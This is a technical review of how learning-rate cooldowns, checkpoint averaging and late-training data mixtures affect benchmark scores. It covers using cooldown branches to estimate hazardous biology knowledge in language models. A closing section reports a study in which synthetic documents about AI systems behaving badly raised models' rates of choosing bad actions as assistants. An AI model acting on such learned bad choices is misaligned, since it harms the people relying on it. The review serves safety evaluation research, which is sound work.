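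At almost the same scale, researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute found hardly any gap. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) looked for "anytime" schedules, which give a good model at every point of a run without a planned end. They trained models with 150 million and 300 million parameters and used a demanding baseline, a separate cosine run tuned for each training length. With weight averaging, a single long run at a constant rate closely tracked the final losses of all those cosine runs, as did a run whose rate fell roughly as 1/√t.

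Their theory, for linear regression, suggests when a constant rate is enough. They consider learning rates that fall as 1/t^γ. If the variance of the data along its i-th most important direction shrinks as i^(−a), and that direction's contribution to the right answer shrinks as i^(−b), the best exponent is

$$\gamma^{*}=\max\left\{1-\frac{a}{b},\,0\right\}$$

When b is no larger than a, much of what the model has to learn lies in the minor directions, and a constant learning rate with averaging is best. When b is larger, the rate should fall during the run even though the weights are averaged. With a = 1.5 and b = 2, for example, it should fall as t^(−0.25). Nobody knows a and b for a real language model's training, so nobody can use the formula to determine which schedule is best for a particular run.

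Tuning may explain some of the disagreement. Meterez and colleagues advise choosing settings that make the averaged model good at all checkpoints. The EPFL team used a constant learning rate that suited cooldowns, as a developer who plans to end the main run with a cooldown would. The ByteDance team suspects that averages do better at higher rates but did not test this in detail.

Evidence from outside language modelling is also mixed. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and developers often train them at a constant learning rate and use an exponential moving average of the weights. Hu, Chen and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 675 million parameters and ran five cooldown branches from it, of 40,000 steps each. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better.

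| Steps at end of branch | Raw | Average only | Cooldown only | Cooldown and average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 13.73 | 9.50 | 9.71 | 9.36 |
| 340,000 | 13.82 | 9.42 | 9.52 | 9.23 |
| 360,000 | 11.58 | 9.27 | 9.61 | 9.32 |
| 380,000 | 11.08 | 9.23 | 9.57 | 9.18 |
| 400,000 | 11.15 | 9.21 | 9.49 | 9.12 |

Averaging alone gave better image quality than the cooldown alone at all five points. Combining the two gave the best result at four of the five, which suggests that averaging alone had not removed all the error. Tian and colleagues saw no benefit from combining them in a language model. The five branches come from one run, so they are weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be.

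The comparison again came out differently on loss than on the quality measure. At 400,000 steps, the cooled model had a very slightly lower loss (0.43696) than the averaged one (0.43738). WSM showed the same split on a language model. The EPFL result therefore conflicts less with the Ant Group and ByteDance results than it first appears to, because it is about loss and they are about test scores. An averaged model can have a slightly higher loss than a cooled model and still match it on tests. Nobody has explained why, and this may not hold for every skill.

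Hu, Chen and colleagues got their best results from a schedule-free optimizer, which averages over a growing part of the run and uses that average to compute each new gradient. The EPFL team had found that cooldowns matched or beat this optimizer on a language model. It also has to be in place from the start of training, so it can't provide a quick test of a run that uses ordinary AdamW.

### When an average is enough

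How well checkpoint averaging substitutes for a cooldown probably depends most on the cooldown's length. At ByteDance, Ant Group and Nvidia, averages matched or beat real cooldowns of 100 to 500 billion tokens, but lost that advantage at a trillion. A branch made only for testing would usually have a cooldown in the shorter range, where the evidence for averaging is good, but the finished model's own cooldown may be much longer.

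A checkpoint average is good enough as a first estimate for following progress, comparing runs at the same learning rate and deciding when to run a real cooldown branch. Near a danger threshold, though, an error of a point or two could change whether the model appears to cross it, and the published comparisons don't cover hazardous knowledge or long agentic tasks.

A developer can measure the error by running one real cooldown early and testing an averaged checkpoint at the same token count. Suppose the cooled branch scores 2 points higher than the average, repeated measurements of that difference vary by about 2 points, and the threshold is 40 per cent. If a later average scores 30 per cent, the cooled score would be about 32, far enough below the threshold to skip the branch. If the average scores 37, the cooled score would be about 39, which is within the 2-point variation of the threshold,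 so the developer should run the cooldown.

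## Llama 3 and OLMo: cooldowns on changed training data

LLM-jp kept its data mixture fixed through each cooldown, but most developers switch to better data around when they start lowering the learning rate. A jump in a branch's scores can then come from the lower rate, the new data or both. *Zamba* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter language model, credits MiniCPM with the first open and detailed account of this practice. During the cooldown, MiniCPM's developers trained the model on high-quality text, including instruction data (requests paired with good answers). Several other teams soon reported similar practices.

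### Separating the learning rate from the data

A developer can separate the two causes by training four copies of one checkpoint on the same number of further tokens. Each copy gets either the old or the new data, and either a constant or a falling learning rate. Suppose they end with these invented scores:

| | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 31% | 36% |
| New data | 38% | 46% |

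The copy with both changes finished 15 points above the copy with neither. Lowering the rate on the old data gave 5 of those points, and switching the data at a constant rate gave 7. The remaining 3 appear only when both changes happen together:

$$\underbrace{46-31}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{(36-31)}_{\text{learning rate}}+\underbrace{(38-31)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{(46-36-38+31)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

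The interaction is positive if the new data helps more when the rate falls, and negative if the falling rate stops the model from learning the new data properly. Using the original checkpoint as the baseline, instead of a copy trained further on the old data at a constant rate, would add the benefit of longer training to the estimated effects of both the new data and the falling rate.

Developers rarely run all four copies. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), covers the two with a falling learning rate. Ai2 started each run from the same 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 4 trillion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero over another 50 billion tokens, using a different data mixture each time. The last column shows results on a sample of 200 problems from GSM8K.

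| Data in the cooldown | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with written answers | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooldown | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Pretraining data | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Selected web text, code and reference works | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Selected web text, mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

A cooldown on the old data produced 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained on multiple-choice tests, but only 1.3 of the 7.0 points gained on tests with written answers. On GSM8K, it lowered the score by 1.5 points, or three questions. Nearly all of the improvement in mathematics came from the new data.

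This probably understates what a cooldown does after a constant-rate phase. OLMo 2 used a cosine schedule planned for 5 trillion tokens and stopped it at 4 trillion. By then the rate had fallen to between a tenth and a fifth of its peak, depending on the schedule's minimum rate, so the cooldown had less noise to remove. LLM-jp cooled down from a full constant rate on unchanged data, and its GSM8K score rose sharply.

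The size of the learning-rate effect also depends on the peak rate. Ai2 trained the same 7-billion-parameter model at four peak rates, from 0.0003 to 0.0012, and cooled each version after 300 billion tokens. The versions trained at higher rates had higher loss before the cooldown and dropped further during it, so all four ended at almost the same loss.

### Meta's test cooldowns

If every branch has the same cooldown, the learning-rate effect mostly cancels out and the comparison shows which data is better. Meta used cooldowns this way in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The paper is often treated as the origin of the method, but it cites similar work by Blakeney and colleagues from the same year. The researchers took a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters and lowered its learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens. The dataset being tested made up 30 per cent of those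 tokens, and the usual mixture made up the rest.

Llama 3's training set had about 15 trillion tokens, so one such test took about 0.3 per cent of the compute needed to train the 8-billion-parameter model. Meta found these tests more efficient than running scaling-law experiments for every small dataset.

Meta also added the training problems of GSM8K and the competition set MATH to a cooldown. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's held-out scores by 24.0 per cent on GSM8K and 6.4 per cent on MATH, though Meta does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. The improvements for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the cooldown data for its released models so that their scores would reflect general ability.

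Meta's explanation is that the large model reasoned well enough without practice on those kinds of problem. A simpler explanation for GSM8K is that the large model had little room to improve, since it scored 96.8 per cent after post-training. This explanation fits MATH less well, since the model scored 73.8 per cent there. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that practice data will raise a large model's score by as many points as it raises a small model's.

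### Microanneals at Ai2

Ai2 made the test cooldowns much shorter and called them microanneals. For OLMo 2, its researchers usually mixed a small mathematical dataset with a similar amount of general web text and lowered the learning rate to zero over the course of training on that mixture. The 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than three ordinary 50-billion-token cooldowns would use.

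| Mathematical data | Tokens in the cooldown (billion) | GSM8K sample | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no cooldown | – | 28.5 | 59.8 |
| Small collection, 35% of the mix | 0.58 | 63.5 | 60.1 |
| Same collection, about 12% of the mix | 1.72 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| TinyGSM, answers in Python code | 3.17 | 25.0 | 60.4 |
| TinyGSM, rewritten in ordinary language | 6.40 | 65.5 | 61.4 |

The model's GSM8K score more than doubled with only about 200 million tokens of mathematics. Those tokens included GSM8K's training problems and copies of them with the numbers changed, so much of the gain may be practice at this type of question.

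The TinyGSM results support that reading. TinyGSM is a set of synthetic problems like those in GSM8K, with answers written as short programs. Training on the programs slightly lowered the score, while training on a version rewritten in words raised it by 37 points. The rewritten version had about twice as many tokens, but that hardly explains a 40-point difference between two versions of the same problems.

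The baseline in these tests was the checkpoint before cooldown, so the scores combine the effects of the data and the learning rate. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on Ai2's next model family, describes a better design. Ai2 compared a standard microanneal, on 5 billion tokens of the candidate data and 5 billion of web text, with a cooldown on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Not every test had this control, and Ai2 still reported many of the mathematical results relative to the model before cooldown.

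Two comparisons with the proper control show gains on some skills and losses on others. The candidate data in the first were multiple-choice questions written from Reddit discussions, and in the second they were synthetic reasoning about math and code. Minerva is a set of harder math problems.

| Cooldown data | MMLU | GSM8K | Minerva | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only, 10 billion tokens | 55.6 | 22.4 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
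| With Reddit questions | 58.8 | 21.2 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| Web text only, 5 billion tokens | 55.2 | 18.4 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| With synthetic reasoning | 53.7 | 26.8 | 13.6 | 19.5 |

The two web-only controls differ by 8 points on HumanEval, so a candidate needs a control of its own length.

The tradeoff was much larger in cooldowns of 100 billion tokens. Ai2 tried one mixture without mathematics, code or written-out reasoning, and another rich in all three but without question-and-answer or instruction data. The model averaged 27.5 on mathematical tests and 66.3 on multiple-choice science tests after the first cooldown, and 60.8 and 62.5 after the second. A developer who ran only the first could think the model much worse at mathematics than a developer who ran only the second.

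Ai2 tested the cooled models from its 100-billion-token candidates twice, first as base models and then after giving each the same brief instruction fine-tuning. It did not describe this second test for the microanneals. Between the first and third candidate mixtures, the average score rose by 1.0 point before fine-tuning but only 0.1 after it. Between the third and fifth, it rose by 2.4 points before and 2.0 after. *MIRA* (2026), a study of how to select mid-training data, also gives every candidate the same fine-tuning before comparing scores, and it includes a model with no mid-training as a control.

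Marin, the open-model project, noted in *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation* that its earlier tests had not controlled carefully for the change of data, and it designed a new comparison to do so. The comparison uses the same cooldown setup with four data mixtures. The first is the original web text and code. The second is Nemotron, a newer web collection, with code. The third adds Ai2's mid-training data to the second, and the fourth also adds Marin's other sources.

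Marin judged the results by loss on a broad range of text, loss on instruction data and accuracy on MMLU. Using all three helps identify practice effects. If a mixture improves MMLU accuracy and instruction loss but not loss on broad text, the model has probably become better at answering questions without becoming much better at language in general.

Marin also ran two much longer cooldowns, from 3.7 to 4.8 trillion tokens, on high-quality data. *Tootsie 8B cooldown v1 ("monumental-jellyfish")* left out synthetic mathematics and Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions, while *Tootsie 8B cooldown v2 ("groovy-parrot")* included both. Comparing the two runs isolates the combined effect of these additions, but not the effect of each one.

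### Practice on test-like material

A small amount of instruction data can change a branch's scores as much as the cooldown itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe a test of this at the Chinese video company Bilibili. They cooled two branches from the same stable-phase checkpoint of a 1.9-billion-parameter model for 50,000 steps each, or about 200 billion tokens. The only difference was that instruction data made up 7 per cent of one branch's training mixture.

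| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

The gains on the first four tests could move a model well up a public ranking. The HellaSwag score fell in this experiment, but among the finished models that Bilibili released, the one with instruction data led on HellaSwag by 18 points. This reversal would be strange if HellaSwag measured only common sense, and it suggests that scores are sensitive to the form of the questions and answers in the training data.

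*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) had already found signs of this across the field. The paper uses "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a test's format or subject during training, including by adding instruction data or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmarks. The model does not have to see the test's actual questions.

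They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and fitted the accuracy A of each as

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

Here C is the pretraining compute, c_e is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the lead of newer models at equal compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

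The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, using about 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 200 million tokens of mathematics for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer ones lost their lead. To check the explanation, the researchers also fine-tuned only some of the older models. Those models gained a lead over the other older models similar to the one the newer models had held, and it disappeared after all the older models were fine-tuned further.

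The newer models' advantage had therefore come mostly from training on the test task. Even so, training on 600,000 mathematical examples may well improve a model's mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable or at least unavoidable, but they object to comparing a model that has had such training with one that hasn't. They propose giving both models the same training on the task, and enough of it, before comparing them.

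For branches, that means fine-tuning each one the same way before testing. This works well for rankings, but less well for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because the same preparation can leave every score too high or too low for that decision. Preparation also requires training examples, which may be expensive or unavailable. This is likely to be a particular problem for hazardous tasks, because developers might not want to create such examples.

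Formatting can also hide a skill. In one set of microanneals, Ai2 used instruction data with special markers separating the turns of a chat. The model had never seen these markers in pretraining, and it began printing them in its answers. It scored 0 on GSM8K, compared with 49.43 when trained on the same data without the markers. The zero was mostly a scoring failure, because the scoring programs could no longer parse the answers. A developer should read some of a branch's answers before trusting a very low score.

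Leaked test questions also had uneven effects. Ai2 searched its data for copies of benchmark questions and ran 100-billion-token cooldowns with and without them. Removing them substantially lowered scores on some reading and mathematics tests. On GSM8K, the cleaned data gave a slightly better score, even though the original data contained the whole benchmark. Marin's developers had seen the same thing and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test.

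### When the best data comes last

Another difficulty with adding new data during the cooldown is that text seen at a very low learning rate barely changes the weights. In a linear cooldown to zero, the last tenth of the tokens accounts for only 1 per cent of the learning rate summed over the cooldown.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, measured the effect with 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained on 30 billion tokens. Some models received the text in random order, and others received it sorted by quality, with the best last. At a constant learning rate, sorting by quality gave a clearly lower loss. The benefit shrank as the cooldown got longer or ended at a lower learning rate.

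Their test scores, averaged over four tests of knowledge and reasoning, fit the same pattern. The constant-rate models are averages of the last six checkpoints.

| Schedule | Random order | Best data last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate with checkpoint averaging | 45.29 | 46.95 | +1.66 |
| WSD cooldown | 46.21 | 45.45 | −0.76 |

The loss in the second row comes almost entirely from one test, so it is safer to conclude that sorting the data did not help than that it did harm. Luo and colleagues got better results by ending the cooldown at about a third of the peak learning rate and averaging checkpoints. In their best setup, sorted data beat random order with a standard cooldown by about 1.6 points.

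Other experiments also suggest moving the best data slightly earlier. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models whose learning rate fell linearly to zero ended with the lowest loss on training batches from slightly before the end, not on the last ones. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) uses such measurements to decide where to put good data. It describes retraining a model several times, each time with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run. The best place for that data was the part of training on which the finished model had the lowest loss.

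This appears to conflict with Bilibili's finding that a cooldown and curated data work well together. Bilibili tested cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without more curated data in the last tenth of training. WSD with curated data scored best, but the same data slightly lowered the score under cosine. When the new data arrived, the learning rate was still high under WSD but already low under cosine, and Li and colleagues suspect that the cosine rate was too low for the model to adapt.

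The most systematic test so far is *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), which covers more than 250 runs. Most runs took a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and trained it on about 21 billion more tokens, including a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage, the model learned the mathematical text better if it came earlier, mixed with web text, but saving it all for the end worked better if the rate stayed constant.

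The lowest loss came from introducing the new data at the full learning rate and starting the cooldown well afterwards. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, the best cooldown covered only the last 10 to 40 per cent of the period with new data. The models were small and were compared by their loss on mathematical text, so these percentages may not apply to a large model's test scores. Still, a branch that changes its data when the cooldown begins may show less of the data's benefit than a finished model with well-planned training would.

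### Choosing data for a branch

A branch meant to estimate a same-budget model should keep the main run's ordinary mixture. A branch meant to estimate the finished model should use the data planned for the end of training, if the developer already has it, because the ordinary mixture will tend to underestimate that model. Ai2's cooldown without mathematics, code and reasoning data scored 27.5 on mathematical tests, while the cooldown on its final mixture scored 57.3. If the safety threshold had been 40, the first result would have looked safe. The same problem would arise if the late data contained hazardous information that is rare in the ordinary mixture.

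If the developer has 200 billion tokens for such a branch, the results on timing suggest training on the new mixture at the full learning rate for the first 120 to 180 billion and cooling down over the rest. The branch may not need to be as long as the planned mid-training, because Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trajectory Soup* that scores in a single mid-training run rose quickly, levelled off and eventually fell. The developer should also test several points along the branch, since the last one may not be the best.

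Ai2 monitored its 32-billion-parameter model by averaging four checkpoints, because regular cooldowns at that size would have taken too much compute. Such an average reflects only what the main run has learned from the ordinary data, so a developer still has to train a copy of the model on the planned data to estimate its benefit.

Training on test-like material is fair when the aim is to measure how much anyone could get out of the current weights, because someone who stole them could do the same. The developer can try several data mixtures and take the best score for each skill, using fresh tasks so that luck or memorised answers don't inflate the result. A single balanced mixture is less suitable, because someone who stole the weights only for mathematics would not care about losses in other skills. Ai2's specialised mixture scored 3.5 points higher in mathematics than its final mixture.

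The same branch could make the model look more generally skilled than it is. A model that has practised thousands of multiple-choice biology questions may score well on another set of them and still be little help with an experiment. To check for this, the developer should also test the branch on biology tasks in a form it has not practised, such as finding the error in a lab protocol, and compare its gain with that of a branch cooled on ordinary text.

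## Deep Ignorance: hazardous biology knowledge and the data of the last training stage

A branch cooled on ordinary web text may understate what the finished model will know about dangerous pathogens, because developers often add scientific papers near the end of a run. The closest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. To test whether removing hazardous text before training keeps a model from gaining that knowledge, the researchers trained several models that differ mainly in how their data was filtered.

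### The two training stages

O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture that was half web text. The other half included 11.5 billion tokens of academic papers, 8.4 billion of instruction tasks from Flan, 3.7 billion of Wikipedia and 1.4 billion from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They used more scientific text than Ai2 had used for OLMo 2 because they wanted the unfiltered model to do well on a test of hazardous biology, so that there would be knowledge for the filters to remove.

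The learning rate followed a cosine schedule in both stages, rather than a WSD schedule. In each stage it rose to 0.0003 over the first 1 per cent of steps, then fell to 0.000012 in the main stage and to zero in the last. The main stage ended at 4 per cent of the peak learning rate, so its final checkpoint had little noise left to remove. Comparing scores at 500 and 550 billion tokens would therefore mostly show the effect of new data and extra training, and would give almost no evidence of how far a raw WSD checkpoint understates hazardous knowledge.

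Deep Ignorance looked for hazardous text by searching for documents with at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong filter removed all of these documents. The weak filter passed them to a small classifier and removed only those it flagged. Both filters also removed many harmless documents. At a much less cautious setting, the classifier flagged 2.02 per cent of documents in the last training stage, more than twice the 0.94 per cent it flagged in the main stage. Documents in the last stage were on average less than half as long, so the difference was larger per billion tokens, with about 36,000 flagged documents compared with 7,700 in the main stage.

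### What the WMDP questions measure

The hazard scores come from the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which contains 1,273 public questions with four options each. A consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and companies developed WMDP, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). The questions cover specialist knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself.

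A high score shows that a model can recognise specialist facts in an exam. O'Brien and colleagues point out that helping someone cause harm may also require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools, which the questions do not test.

Many WMDP questions simply test advanced science. *Token Buncher* (2025) describes a significant portion of the benchmark as benign specialist knowledge. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers read 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions and judged 20 harmless. *SHRED* (2026) compares the correct answers with the collection of hazardous papers that accompanies WMDP. In biology, 93 per cent of the answers share at least one long word with the papers, but many of these matches are coincidences, and a substantial share of all WMDP questions depends on knowledge from other text. A branch's score can therefore rise because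 the model has learned more general biology.

The test also leaves little room for higher scores. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 78 to 86 per cent for four finished open models, and Amazon's Nova Premier scored 84. An early branch of a large model may already score close to that, which would hide most of what later data adds. Refusals hardly affect these scores. Of the four open models, only gpt-oss-120b refused any questions, and it refused 0.6 per cent of those on biology. Refusal training could lower a model's score much more on a test that openly asks for harmful help.

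### Guessing and answer format

Always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on the biology questions, against 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three language models the options without the question, and the models picked the right answer 50 to 55 per cent of the time. The team then removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way, leaving a stricter set of 868. On that set, the models' scores without the question work out at 27, 29 and 34 per cent, so most of the shortcuts they had used are gone. Some of the removed questions may just have been easy, so the stricter set is probably harder as well as fairer.

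Another version hides the options from the model. For each possible answer a, consisting of n tokens, the team calculated how probable the model found it as a continuation of the question q:

$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(a_i\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those with options like "all of the above", which make no sense without the list.

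| Model | All questions | Stricter set | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance, unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Deep Ignorance, filtered | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 66.4% | 56.5% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, is 8 points ahead of the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model on the full set but level with it when the answer options are hidden. The test format could therefore change a developer's conclusion about whether one model knows more than the other.

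A simple correction for guessing makes the difference between formats clearer. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy A is

$$A=k+\frac{1-k}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{A-0.25}{0.75}$$

For the unfiltered model, k is 37 per cent on all questions, 24 per cent on the stricter set and 15 per cent with the options hidden. For the filtered model, it is 22, 12 and 2 per cent. Filtering appears to remove 42 per cent of the knowledge when measured on all questions, but 84 per cent when the options are hidden. The correction is crude, because partial knowledge often helps a model rule out an option, but it shows that a danger threshold means little unless the developer also specifies the question format.

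The filtered model might have scored lower partly because it had less practice with this kind of question. To check, the team trained both models on another 36 million tokens of exam questions, after removing any that their word list flagged. Both gained about 2 points on the stricter set, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points. O'Brien and colleagues think the models had already learned the question format from the instruction tasks in the last stage. A branch cooled only on web text would not have had that practice, so it could score low for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of biology.

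Late data can also raise scores without teaching any true biology. To try to weaken the filtered models' knowledge further, the researchers added documents containing deliberately false biology to the last training stage, but scores on several tests tended to rise. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

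### How much the last stage adds

Deep Ignorance filtered the data in either both training stages or neither, and varied only the strength of the filters. Measuring how much hazardous knowledge comes from the last stage would have required a model with the filter in only one stage.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in last stage | Stricter set | Options hidden | Mean of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
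| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong | Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Strong | Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Weak | Weak | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Weak | Strong | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

Filtering lowered the score by 6 to 9 points on the stricter set and by 10 to 12 points when the answer options were hidden. The average score on the general tests (MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag) hardly fell.

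The choice of filter in the last stage made no clear difference. On the stricter set, the models with the strong filter in that stage scored about 1.5 points higher than those with the weak one, contrary to expectation. With 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference is probably due to chance. The drop from the unfiltered model to the filtered ones therefore reflects both stages together, and the results do not show how much each contributed.

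O'Brien and colleagues do not report hazard scores for their models at 500 billion tokens, just before the last stage. On the download page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI says only that models from the last stage are generally the most capable because they have trained the longest.

A short search found no other measurement from 2025 or 2026 of hazardous knowledge along a training run, or before and after a cooldown. This is the main gap in the evidence for using cooldown branches as hazard tests. Related work has mostly studied other outcomes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, researchers have posed the forecasting problem most explicitly for memorisation, using partly trained checkpoints to predict whether a model will memorise a particular passage. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*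 (2026) studies timing, but for toxicity and general harms, and its researchers expect that specific dangers such as biological weapons would need additional work.

EleutherAI has released the 500-billion-token checkpoints and others from along the run, so a researcher could fill part of the gap by testing them without any training. A researcher could also separate the effects of the two stages by training the unfiltered checkpoint on filtered data in the last stage. A full run took about 15,600 H100 GPU-hours, so this last eleventh would take about 1,400.

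The closest evidence so far comes from general exam knowledge. A cooldown on better data raised OLMo 2's MMLU score only about a point more than a cooldown on ordinary data did. The effect on hazardous biology knowledge could be larger, because fewer documents cover the subject and a science-rich mixture contains many more of them than an ordinary one.

### When AI-related text enters training

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) also used 6.9-billion-parameter models, and it did compare adding data at different stages of training. The added data consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI behaved well in the documents given to some models and badly in those given to others. The team then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action as an AI assistant.

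The main stage again had 500 billion tokens and the last stage 50 billion. One group of models trained on the documents throughout both stages, and another only in the last stage. A third group trained on them in an extra billion tokens after the last stage, during which the learning rate rose again and then fell to zero. The table shows the percentage of bad choices before and after the same post-training.

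| When the documents entered | Tokens of documents | Good AI, before | Good AI, after | Bad AI, before | Bad AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Last stage only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Extra training at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Before post-training, documents added late had a larger effect than documents included throughout training, even though the models trained on them throughout had seen eleven times as many. The ranking was the same on a separate set of questions for which the team had written no documents. But the late documents were also more concentrated, which may explain part of the result. They made up half of the extra billion tokens, compared with only about 1 per cent of the earlier stages.

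Post-training reduced the effects of late data. Documents about well-behaved AI in the extra training reduced bad choices by 44 points before post-training but by only 20 after it. Documents about badly behaved AI increased bad choices by 29 points before post-training and by 11 after it. Testing a branch without post-training could therefore overestimate how much late data will change the finished model's behaviour.

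Tice and colleagues also tested the models every 8.4 billion tokens during the last stage. Most were already close to their final rate of bad choices early in that stage, so a branch may need only part of the planned data to show such an effect. It is harder to explain why the model that had received documents about badly behaved AI from the start made far fewer bad choices after the first 8.4 billion tokens of the last stage, although the share of those documents had not changed. The last stage also introduced multiple-choice practice, so part of the drop may have come from the model learning how to answer the questions.

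These results are about what a model tends to choose, and its knowledge may respond differently. A model can learn a general tendency from many documents that make the same point, but it has to learn each specialist fact from the few documents that contain it. O'Brien and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain why filtering seems to work better against knowledge than against toxic behaviour.

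Tice and colleagues trained their baseline from the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, but with a different last stage. Testing their baseline and the finished unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model on the WMDP questions would show how much the last 50 billion tokens can change the score, though the learning rate and the length of the training passages also differed.

### Three data mixtures for a branch

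Suppose a developer plans to finish training a model on a mixture of web text, scientific papers and instruction data, and wants an early hazard score. The cooldown branch could use ordinary web text, the planned mixture, or a mixture with much more specialist science.

A branch cooled down on ordinary web text will probably score lower on hazardous biology knowledge than the finished model. *Deep Ignorance* found that relevant text was more common in the last-stage mixture than in web text, and that removing it from both stages lowered the hazard score. These results suggest, but do not directly show, that the last stage supplies a large part of the effect. The shortfall may be larger for large models, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. The shortfall also matters for current models, because Reflection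 AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model with 501 billion parameters, lists "STEM and other niche knowledge" as part of the mid-training data.

A branch on the planned mixture should come closest to the finished model's score. If the branch starts early, its score will probably still be too low, because the finished model will also have been trained on the rest of the main run's data. OLMo 2 7B, which was trained on several trillion tokens, scores 15 points higher on the stricter set than the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, but its data and training settings also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of longer training alone.

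Ordinary post-training may change the hazard score very little. The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 scores 2 points lower than the base model on the stricter set and 2 points higher with the answer options hidden. Safeguards that suppress hazardous knowledge could lower the score much more, but they often fail once someone modifies the weights. For a model with such safeguards, the branch's score is therefore a better guide to what someone who stole the weights could obtain.

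A branch trained on specialist science is likely to score too high if it starts late in the run and the finished model will see less science. If it starts early, it could still score too low, because the missing main-run training could outweigh the richer data. There is little direct evidence. O'Brien and colleagues chose a science-heavy mixture to raise the WMDP score, but they did not train an unfiltered model on an ordinary mixture for comparison. Tice and colleagues measured a strong effect of concentrated late text on behaviour, but applying that result to biological knowledge is an inference.

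The science branch is more useful for estimating the most that anyone could get from the current weights. Ordinary published science is enough, so the developer need not collect hazardous material. Even this branch may understate what a model can do with documents in its prompt, because the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models answered well when the prompt contained the relevant passage.

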